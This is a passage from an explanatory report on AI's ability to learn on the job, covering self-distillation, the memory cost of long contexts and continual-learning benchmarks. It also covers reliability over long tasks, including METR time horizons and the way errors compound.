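| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No new training, but with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

The self-distilled model, relying only on its weights, did nearly as well as the original model did when given the right article. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught one model three skills in turn: answering science questions, choosing software tools and reasoning about medical cases. The model kept each skill while learning the next when trained with self-distillation, but under ordinary training its performance on each skill dropped once training moved on.

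Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training and took roughly four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns in context. On the science questions, it did worse than ordinary training for a model with 3 billion weights, but better by four percentage points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion. This is some evidence that learning on the job would arrive gradually, since the method improves along with an ability that developers are already improving. The experiment also used cleaner material than a workplace would provide, because the researchers supplied good example answers and left learning from noisy material, such as conversations with users, to future work.

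### What happens when the learning is repeated

Learning on the job requires repeated successful updates. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated updates on small models that answer questions by searching the web. In each round, the model attempted tasks, another model summarised the lessons, and training moved those lessons into the weights. When the lessons recorded details of particular searches, performance rose after the first round but later fell below that of the original model. About 94% of these lessons contained names or phrases specific to one search. The gains lasted longer when the lessons stated general principles.

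The results also depended on how the teacher received the lessons. When the teacher had the same full set of lessons throughout a task, the model from the third round answered too early about 64% of the time, sometimes without searching at all. When a selector chose relevant lessons at each step, this never happened.

Chen and colleagues found it more stable to train on answers written by the teacher than on the student's own, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues had found the opposite. An important difference is that Shenfeld's teacher worked from expert examples and Chen's from lessons drawn from the model's own attempts. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) offers a partial explanation. On tasks where the student failed every attempt, training on its own answers brought only marginal improvement, while training on the teacher's answers still taught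 it a lot. A teacher that corrects a hopeless attempt line by line may never show the student a good one. This seriously limits training on the student's own answers as a way to learn on the job, where the most valuable lessons often concern things the worker can't yet do.

The effect of repeated updates could also make the ability to learn on the job arrive suddenly. If each weekly update preserves 98% of a model's older skill and the losses compound, only 36% is left after 50 weeks. If each update preserves 99.9%, 95% is left. An improvement of less than two percentage points per update would turn a system that is useless after a year into one that an employer could keep, even if researchers had approached it in small steps.

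### Why contexts cannot keep growing

If updating the weights is this difficult, developers could try to keep all of a worker's experience in the context window. Patel's argument against doing so indefinitely rests on a comparison of memory use in Llama 3 70B. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token so that it can refer back to them later. Llama 3 70B stores two sets of 1,024 numbers in each of its 80 layers, at two bytes per number:

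memory per token in context = 80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 320 KB, or about 2.6 million bits

Its weights contain 70 billion numbers of 16 bits each, which training produced from 15 trillion tokens:

memory per training token in the weights = 70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion = about 0.075 bits

The context therefore uses about 35 million times as much memory per token. Around 430,000 tokens of context take up as much memory as all the model's weights. If an employee reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day, six months of work comes to about 6 million tokens, or 2 terabytes, for one system in one job. This memory grows with every day of experience, while the weights stay the same size however much they are trained. Patel concludes that experience must eventually go back into the weights. He also thinks compression helps a learner to generalise, because the learner has to keep the useful lessons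 and drop the transcript.

But the comparison measures storage rather than knowledge. Weights mostly keep what trillions of tokens have in common, while the context keeps a nearly full record. Patel acknowledges that developers can also shrink that record. If they could compress it a thousandfold without losing anything important, six months of work would fit into 2 gigabytes. His argument is much stronger against a context that grows indefinitely than against one that covers an employee's first six months.

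Moving experience into weights is inefficient, because models learn far less from a single example through weight updates than from seeing it in context. One of Patel's more speculative answers is "dreaming", in which a model would build simulations of its work and practise in them. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing system that could probably beat a human novice after each had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game. It played dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one, but simulating an office would be much harder.

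Patel imagines AI learning on the job by the end of 2027. An AI would work alongside someone for a week, and if that person approved, the base model would use self-distillation, dreaming or some method nobody has invented yet to absorb what the AI had learned. Everyone's sessions would improve the same model, which could then take on work slightly further from its original training. By then, he suggests, AI would improve mainly through use rather than through training before release.

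### Whether language models can learn like this at all

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a model cannot acquire the ability to learn continually just by imitating people. He imagines training a language-model-style network to copy another program as that program learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. The program improves by changing its own weights, but the imitator's weights are fixed once its training ends. To keep copying the program's improvement, the imitator would have to reproduce the effects of an entire learning algorithm without changing its weights, which Byrnes thinks is impossible in practice. A language model that imitates human writing is in a similar position, because the people who wrote the text were changing their brains as they learned.

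In another thought experiment, developers remove everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data and then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on the textbooks, because each new concept depends on several others and the model has to make sense of them all again, in a limited number of processing steps, each time it produces a token. A commenter replied that the model could write itself a clear explanation of a matrix and use that as a starting point for harder ideas, and that reinforcement learning could make it good at this. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain clear explanations.

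Even if Byrnes is right, the consequences for most jobs may be limited. A new employee learning a firm's filing system and a manager's taste mostly applies familiar concepts to new facts, rather than mastering a new branch of mathematics. His argument also concerns models with fixed weights, so it doesn't rule out self-distillation. He expects someone to invent a true continual learning algorithm eventually.

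Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, wants to start again with a different design. According to the summary in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, he thinks language models can't learn on the job however large they get, and that a new architecture will make them obsolete. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, argue that the world is far more complex than any model or simulator, so a system's approximations will keep going out of date unless it keeps learning.

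Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets little-used parts of a network so that they can learn again. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes Sutton's proposed design, in which every part learns continually and each weight has its own learned step size. In the two-weight example, a small step size for w₁ would protect task A but make the model learn task B slowly. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-weight system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, but it has not shown anything close to that.

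Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, is sceptical for more practical reasons. He told Transformer that Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Existing methods still depend on people to supply prepared data, and on careful rules about which parts of the model to update and when. If several parts learn at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. A system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting what it knew. Shenfeld and colleagues made progress on preventing overwriting, but they chose the data and the tasks themselves.

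### What developers had released by December 2026

Douglas and Amodei, both at Anthropic, were much more optimistic than Liu. Douglas's prediction of a satisfying solution in 2026 is hard to score because he didn't define "satisfying". Others expected a longer wait. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to fix the problems of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning. In *Perspectives on continual learning* (2026), a small survey of AI safety researchers, five of the seven who answered the question gave less than a 50% chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years.

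By December 2026, chatbots and programming agents kept notes, businesses could train adapters on data they had prepared, and Cursor updated shared models from the behaviour of all its users. But no product on the market gave an employer a general-purpose worker whose weights changed as it learned that employer's job. The start-up Engram is aiming for something closer to this, and its founders describe in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* a future in which everyone has their own model that is always training.

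Research was moving faster than products. In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to maths problems and the means to run itself. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that the model found an internal pattern that distinguished its finished answers from those that ran out of space, and weakened that pattern. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may come to see the paper as a major turning point. The model worked out for itself what was going wrong, which is part of what Liu asks for. But it had graded answers to work from, which few office jobs provide.

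## Whether notes and long contexts can replace learning on the job

AI products' inability to learn an employer's work by changing their weights keeps AI out of jobs only if nothing else can serve the same purpose. A worker who forgot everything overnight might still be worth employing if she could read a year's files each morning, and several people in AI think language models are in roughly that position.

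### The case that no new ability is needed

Dario Amodei argued in a February 2026 interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) that models already learn in two ways. Training gives them knowledge and skills far broader than any one person's, and in-context learning adapts them to the task at hand. He compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens of context can hold days of human learning, because a person would need days or weeks to read that much. He thought the two together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and was confident that they could generate trillions of dollars in revenue. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two, but he expected models to get most of the way to these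 outcomes without it.

At the earlier rate of 50,000 tokens a day, an office employee would fill a million-token window in 20 working days. Patel's comparison is with an editor six months into the job, whose raw record would not fit. If a system reduced each day to 2,000 tokens of notes and kept half the window free for current work, the other half would hold 250 days of notes, about a working year. The notes for an ordinary job could therefore fit, but it is less clear whether 2,000 tokens can record what mattered about a day, and whether a model can find and apply the right ones in 500,000 tokens of notes.

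Amodei's main evidence came from programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code, and he rarely sees complaints that Claude Code hasn't worked at the company for a year. A new programmer may need six months to understand a large codebase, whereas the model reads it into its context and starts work. Patel replied that programmers have an unusual advantage because a codebase is a written memory, and he doubted that many other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his own view, since reading had replaced months of learning in at least this case. They largely agree about code but disagree about how many other jobs leave such a complete record, and neither had a count of those jobs.

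Patel also doubted how much the coding agents were achieving. He pointed to a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working in repositories they knew well, felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that the benefit inside Anthropic was unambiguous, and estimated the overall speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

Patel gave his own video editors as an example of a job with no codebase. Amodei imagined a system that would watch the earlier interviews, read what people said about them online, study the history of edits and question Patel and his staff. He guessed that such a system was one to three years away, and that the obstacle was getting models to use a computer reliably. Patel thought a second obstacle would remain, because models now did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips but he still couldn't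 teach them to do it better.

He also asked why, if models adapt so well in context, companies sell AI developers training exercises that teach a model to use Slack. Amodei said the exercises were meant to help models generalise, not to cover every skill. He said GPT-1 generalised poorly after training on a narrow range of text, while GPT-2 did much better after training on a broad sample of the internet, and he expected a wide range of training tasks to have the same effect.

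Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, had answered Patel's original essay in 2025 in his newsletter, Interconnects, calling continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thought models mostly lacked information, and he knew of nobody who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form that a model could easily read. GPT-5 Pro estimated his own newsletter's archive at about 500,000 tokens, few enough to fit into an existing model's context window, but he had never tried it. He expected better tools for managing context in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. He conceded that without such tools the models were hopeless at continual learning. He also rejected judging models by how humans learn, arguing that aircraft makers stopped trying to build a bird long ago.

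Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a company of AI agents could collect data from its own work and retrain the agents on it. The organisation would then learn as a whole, so no single agent would have to. Cursor's frequent updates are a small version of this, but they depend on human engineers and on far more data than one person's job produces. The idea therefore suits large-scale, repetitive work best.

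Patel objects that written notes fail to capture a skill, and uses the saxophone as his example. The comparison seems right for taste and touch. It is less convincing for facts such as which supplier invoices late, because people also learn those from notes.

### Measuring what a system learns

A system that does well in its tenth week may have learned a great deal, or it may have been good on the first day. To tell these apart, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system on the same problems in two ways, once keeping its experience and once starting afresh every time:

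gain = (score with experience − score without it) ÷ (highest possible score − score without it)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 when it starts fresh and 55 with experience, its gain is 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. A model that is simply better at databases scores higher in both runs, so its general ability doesn't count as learning.

The benchmark came out in June 2026 and has 301 problems in six sequences. The systems fix issues in one codebase, map radio transmitters from repeated scans, estimate patient survival across medical studies, answer questions about an unfamiliar database, play poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, and forecast furniture sales. Each sequence has a hidden regularity that a system can discover only through experience. In the database, for example, the tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other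 goods. The system answers 40 questions, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each, and scores higher the fewer it needs. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience ought to help. (Tencent's CL-bench has almost the same name but tests whether a model can apply new knowledge from documents in its context.)

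The table shows the gain, in per cent, for the three models that Asawa and colleagues tried with more than one method:

| How the system keeps its experience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 25.4 | 20.1 | 6.2 |
| Programming agent (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9 | 14.6 | – |
| Notepad that the model keeps itself | 18.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
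| Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | – | 20.2 | – |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | – | 8.6 | – |

With the whole history in context, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% and Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%. All 12 systems learned something on average, but the best achieved only about a quarter of the available improvement.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than using systems built to manage memory. The results for ACE support this, since it gained less than half as much as the plain context with the same model and cost more than three times as much to run. But Mem0 matched the plain context on gain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad. The figures differ a little on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, where Mem0 is ahead of the plain context by 22.4% to 18.9%. I would not rank those two systems,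 because their margins of error are six to nine points. The results are also little evidence about a job that lasts a year, when the whole history no longer fits in the context.

Learning was also uneven across the tasks. Sonnet with its whole history improved clearly at sales forecasting and radio mapping, but hardly improved at poker, the medical studies or the codebase. The codebase result fits Amodei's view that familiarity matters little to a coding agent, but Sonnet would have produced the same result if it had failed to remember the repository. GPT-5.4 with its whole history learned within a run of similar problems but carried almost nothing over when conditions changed. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback.

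The benchmark has no human scores yet, so nobody knows whether a good analyst would gain 40% or 90% on the same problems. The leaderboard still lists only the original 12 systems. None of them changed its weights, and none uses a model newer than April 2026.

### Faster work, but seldom better work

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether experience makes agents' work better or only quicker. Five agents worked through series of three to five related data-analysis problems, with 30 minutes allowed for most problems. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, code and results from problem to problem, while another started each problem afresh. The experienced copies led by an average of 24 points out of 100 a quarter of the way through the allotted time, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline.

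Most of the experienced copies' early lead came from reaching a first working answer sooner, by about nine minutes for the agent that benefited most. After that, they improved no faster than the fresh copies. An employer paying by the hour would value the saved time, but Patel's editors presumably also learned to make cuts that a newcomer would not make, no matter how much time they had.

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found a similar result with ordinary tasks not designed to reward learning. Agents worked through up to 40 software issues from one repository, or up to 20 errands on a simulated phone, in a single session. On the software issues, all three models inspected 24 to 32% fewer files than when they started each issue afresh. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved about as many issues either way. DeepSeek v4 Pro reduced its effort the most, rushed into broad edits,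 and solved fewer tasks in every setting, by 5.9 percentage points on average. For the two stronger models, knowing the codebase saved work without raising the success rate, which is roughly what Amodei's account predicts.

How much experience helps depends on what the tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., June 2026) compared ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences designed so that agents could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or workflows. The designed sequences revealed clear differences between memory designs. On ordinary sequences, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 connected subtasks in each of five domains, found that working through them in order generally helped, but the amount varied widely between models and domains. A payroll clerk's months resemble one another far more than a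 consultant's projects do, so we should expect the benefit of experience to vary between jobs too.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) most closely resembles a real job. More than 50 practitioners wrote 120 series of five assignments, covering 89 roles. In one series, an engineer who maintains an old processor design works out what an upgrade would involve, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fix, gets the result through a security review and writes up the faults for customers. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist before moving to the next assignment. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, completing 42% of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each and 48% when it could revise once after feedback. It finished 28 of the 120 series.

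These scores measure how well agents do the work, but not how much they learn, because the exam has no comparison run in which the agent loses its memory. With the second attempt allowed, Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 86% of series and the fifth in 23%. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, so this drop does not by itself show that Opus 5 failed to build on experience. Of the assignments it reached, it passed 66% at the second stage, 69% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 70% at the fifth. These rates don't decline steadily, although the series that reached the later stages were probably the easier ones.

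The exam does give Lambert some support. Six models were each run in two agent programs, and with feedback they completed an average of 28% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw. The software around a model clearly matters a great deal, but these two programs differ in more than how they keep notes.

### How notes and long contexts go wrong

In one of Froger and colleagues' phone sessions, an agent wrote a small program to fetch the user's contacts and set it to stop at 130. The agent saved the program and reused it for later tasks without removing the limit. Across the three models, tasks with a fixed-limit program like this succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 87% for tasks with a program that checked it had fetched everything. The agents weren't assigned to one kind of program or the other, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

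A correct lesson can also do harm when applied to the wrong kind of task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent collect tested instructions while repairing code from several recurring families of tasks. With one shared memory for all the families, the agent did slightly worse than one that never updated its memory. When it retrieved only the instructions for the family at hand, it did better than both. Sorting instructions by task helps, as Lambert would expect, but in an office someone first has to recognize which kind of task a new problem is.

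Qin and colleagues tested passing on only written "insight cards", on which agents recorded a claim, its evidence and the conditions under which it might fail. Relevant cards gave three of four agents a better first answer than cards from an unrelated series did, but they did not reliably lead to a better final answer. For two of the agents, the unrelated cards helped the final answer about as much.

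Keeping the full record instead of notes also caused problems. Patel had told Amodei that people see models get worse as contexts grow very long. Froger and colleagues raised the context window for the software issues from 200,000 tokens to a million, so that a session could hold up to 900,000 tokens of raw history. All three models solved fewer issues than they did from a fresh start. GPT-5.4's score fell by 4.3 points, Opus 4.6's by 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro's by 15.1.

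Amodei attributed such losses to developers training a model on short contexts and then selling it with long ones, and he regarded closing that gap as an engineering problem. Another of Froger and colleagues' experiments partly supports this. They trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on runs of six tasks that continued a session already about 100,000 tokens long, and rewarded it both for each task and for the results of later ones. On software issues, which the training had not included, the model then scored 6.0 points lower than when it started fresh. The same model trained on single tasks scored 21.9 points lower. Ordinary training before release can therefore improve how a model copes with a long history, although this model still did worse with the history than without it.

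### Learning from explanations and from outcomes

Notes contain some explanation, but in many jobs people have to learn from outcomes alone, such as a clip doing well or a client leaving. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much this difference matters for language models. Each model attempted a mathematical programming problem, received either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code, and then attempted the same kind of problem with different inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of these second problems after the full explanation and 6% after the answer alone. GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34%. Three of the seven models solved none from answers alone, with unfinished attempts counted as failures.

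The large gap is unsurprising, because adapting someone else's code is much easier than working out a method. It still matters for employers, because an expert who can explain a procedure can already write it down for a model, while one who can only recognize good work when they see it has much less to write down.

Another part of the benchmark tests a skill that is hard to write down. The model has up to 20 questions to uncover the hidden explanation of a strange story, having seen the full solutions to six earlier stories. Those solutions don't reveal the new explanation, but they could teach the model to ask better questions. Only one of five models, Qwen 3.6 Plus, clearly improved, from 24 to 37 points out of 100. The other four changed by between −4 and +6 points, which could all have been chance. Hints about the current story raised average scores by 39 to 57 points, but most of that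 gain disappeared once the hints stopped. Of these tests, this one is the closest to Patel's saxophone example, and the results mostly support him. However, six stories give a model little to learn from, and stronger models were available by then.

### Whether newer models learn more

The research group Epoch AI has tracked learning across several model releases with *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which a model plays an obscure card-based board game ten times. Only the better of its last two games counts. One game takes an experienced person two to four hours. The model's context fills up several times per game, so it has to rely on its own notes for details. Epoch AI compares the result with the same model's result when it plays only two games. In July 2026, the extra practice either made no measurable difference or made results worse. By October, it helped Claude Opus 5.5 achieve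 five more of the game's 21 objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models two or three more.

That is a large change in three months, and it happened without updating the models' weights during play. However, the result comes from only one game, and an independent audit in July found that the set-up probably understated what models could learn. Agents left contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes in their notes, so the auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. It has since seen more capable models take better notes and learn more.

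Other tests don't show the same trend. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points higher with experience, but the stronger Opus 5 finished 0.9 points lower. Opus 5 had less to gain because it already scored about 80 out of 100 from a fresh start, compared with 70 for Sonnet. That can't be the whole reason, because Asawa and colleagues used a measure that accounts for how much room a model has to improve, and Opus 4.7 still learned less than Sonnet 4.6. Another possible reason is that a half-hour data problem contains little that a strong model needs experience to discover, unlike a complicated board game.

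For an employer, a model's higher initial skill can make up for slow learning on the job. Patel gave models five out of ten for their work on his podcast in June 2025 and perhaps seven for choosing clips the following February, though they had learned nothing from him in between. If a later model starts at nine, he may no longer care that it doesn't improve on the job.

### Which jobs written context already serves

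The second premise of the argument for sudden automation is that AI lacks the ability in question and nothing can substitute for it. Both claims are too strong for learning on the job. Current systems learn from experience, but weakly and unevenly. The best of them improved noticeably during 2026 on Epoch AI's measure. Substitutes also work, though much better for some kinds of job than for others.

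Notes and long contexts work best where the employer, or the work itself, has already recorded what a newcomer needs to know. Software is the clearest case. The same is probably true for a clerk applying published rules or an analyst using a well-documented database. Some delegated work needs little memory. In a simulation by Cheng, Xu and colleagues, models ran a vending-machine business for a year, dealing with refunds, phishing and broken machines. At each decision, they saw only the current state of the business and up to eight recent summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 completed all five of its year-long runs, with an average profit of about $2,800.

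Written context helps much less with editing to one person's taste, managing a ten-year relationship with a client, or running a project whose rules keep changing. This work requires learning from outcomes and noticing when old lessons no longer apply, which is where the systems in these tests most often failed. An employer can bring some of this work within an AI's reach by recording meetings or asking an editor to explain each cut. These changes take effort and reorganisation, so the AI would not be a drop-in remote worker, but a firm may prefer making them to waiting for an AI that is.

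Nobody has measured what fraction of the blocked jobs employers could open to automation this way. The jobs still blocked would be those with the least written down, where developers also have the least material for training a model in advance.

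## Reliability over long tasks

Reliability over long tasks is another candidate for the missing ability that holds back automation, since an employee who knows everything about a job can still lose it by making a serious mistake every few days. Greenblatt complained that programming agents in 2025 got confused and were poor at acting independently, which is closer to a lack of reliability than to a lack of memory.

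As in Kremer's function, small errors compound over a long task. Suppose the task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent of one another, and a single mistake ruins the result. Then:

chance of finishing the task = pⁿ

An agent that is 99% accurate per step finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% accurate finishes it 90% of the time. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look sudden on whole tasks. If accuracy per step starts at 96% and the error rate halves every year, the agent finishes 2% of its 100-step tasks at first, then 13%, 37%, 61% and 78% over the next four years. Within three years it goes from failing almost every task to finishing most of them, and then it improves more slowly because fewer failures are left to remove.

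AI researchers have argued about this effect before. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored barely above chance and models above a certain size scored much higher. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. In arithmetic, for example, a model earned credit only if every digit was right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score on five-digit answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When they gave partial credit instead, the improvement looked smooth.

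Partial credit is useful for forecasting because it shows progress before a model can complete any of the tasks. But all-or-nothing scoring often matches how employers judge work. For example, a payment sent to the wrong account is worth nothing even if the clerk got nine of the ten steps right.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating success to human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Agents are usually several times faster than people, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon doesn't necessarily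 work for 16 hours. By a 16-hour task, METR means work like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem, rather than 16 separate one-hour problems that several people could do at once.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

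The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it had timed people on only five of 31 long tasks. Most human times in the November update are estimates too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the earlier analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress.

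However, a tenfold increase in the horizon is harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model that had just mastered three-minute tasks therefore needed little further improvement to manage 30-minute ones, but much more to go from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones.

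One of the bigger surprises in the series was still small by AI Impacts' standard. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. A 131-day doubling time would have predicted about seven and a half hours. The difference equals about three months of progress at that rate, but the margin of error runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 may not have been ahead of the trend at all.

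### From half the time to nearly always

Few employers would keep someone whose work failed half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to estimate what an agent can do more reliably. He found that METR's early results fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it has an even chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For any success rate p:

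horizon at success rate p = 50% horizon × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last two columns hold for a task of any fixed length.

| Required success rate | Longest task the agent can do | Doublings needed after reaching 50% | Wait at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 1.6 | 7 months |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 2.7 | 11 months |
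| 99% | 14 minutes | 6.1 | 2 years |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 9.4 | 3 years 2 months |

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete an eight-hour task 0.4% of the time. A year later, after its horizon had doubled three times, it would succeed 50% of the time, after two years 92%, and after three years 99%. A marketing team that picks the best of several drafts might use it after the first year, while a payroll office might have to wait until the end of the third.

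These figures for 99% are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar.

Employers could also let an agent try again, but this would help only with tasks that it sometimes completes and sometimes fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the attempts were independent, each with a 50% chance of success, seven would produce at least one success 99% of the time. Someone would still have to recognise the successful attempt.

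The mixed results also give a rough idea of how much work a model fails to do only because it is unreliable. METR's tasks included 19 that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. If it had always matched its best attempts, it could have solved all 14 reliably, but the other five needed something besides consistency.

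### Why the failure rate is not constant

Ord later changed his mind about the constant failure rate, concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). For a given 50% horizon, a declining rate makes high reliability harder to reach, because more of the failures come early, where they affect even short tasks. Another analysis that Zhao cites describes the decline with a parameter that equals 1 when the rate is constant, and estimates it at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that would shorten the 99% horizon from 14 minutes to between 50 seconds and 9 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an 80% horizon of only 3 to 4 hours for models with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, also below the five hours that a constant rate predicts.

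Zhao shows, however, that we can't infer from these curves how the risk of failure changes during a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have one of 16 hours, with constant risk in each. The agent would complete 73% of one-hour tasks. Extrapolating from that at a constant rate gives 28% success on four-hour tasks, but the actual figure would be 45%, because the agent still completes most of the easier tasks. The risk of failure therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

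Zhao measured the effect of length directly by giving two open-weight models the same calculation at two lengths and comparing their accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those shared early steps when the task had twice as many steps in total. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists in the prompt, though the first model's prompt had grown by only 144 tokens. So p can fall as n rises, and multiplying an agent's accuracy on short tasks would then overstate its success on long ones.

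Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models the plan and the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The models were more likely to make mistakes when the context already contained their own errors. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before each answer greatly reduced it.

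Recovery from errors works in the opposite direction. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do any harm, then:

chance of finishing the task = (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time if it never repairs its mistakes, and 90% of the time if it repairs nine out of ten. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none does equally well.

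In METR's original data, people succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but notes that the data also mix people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

### Computer use and whole working days

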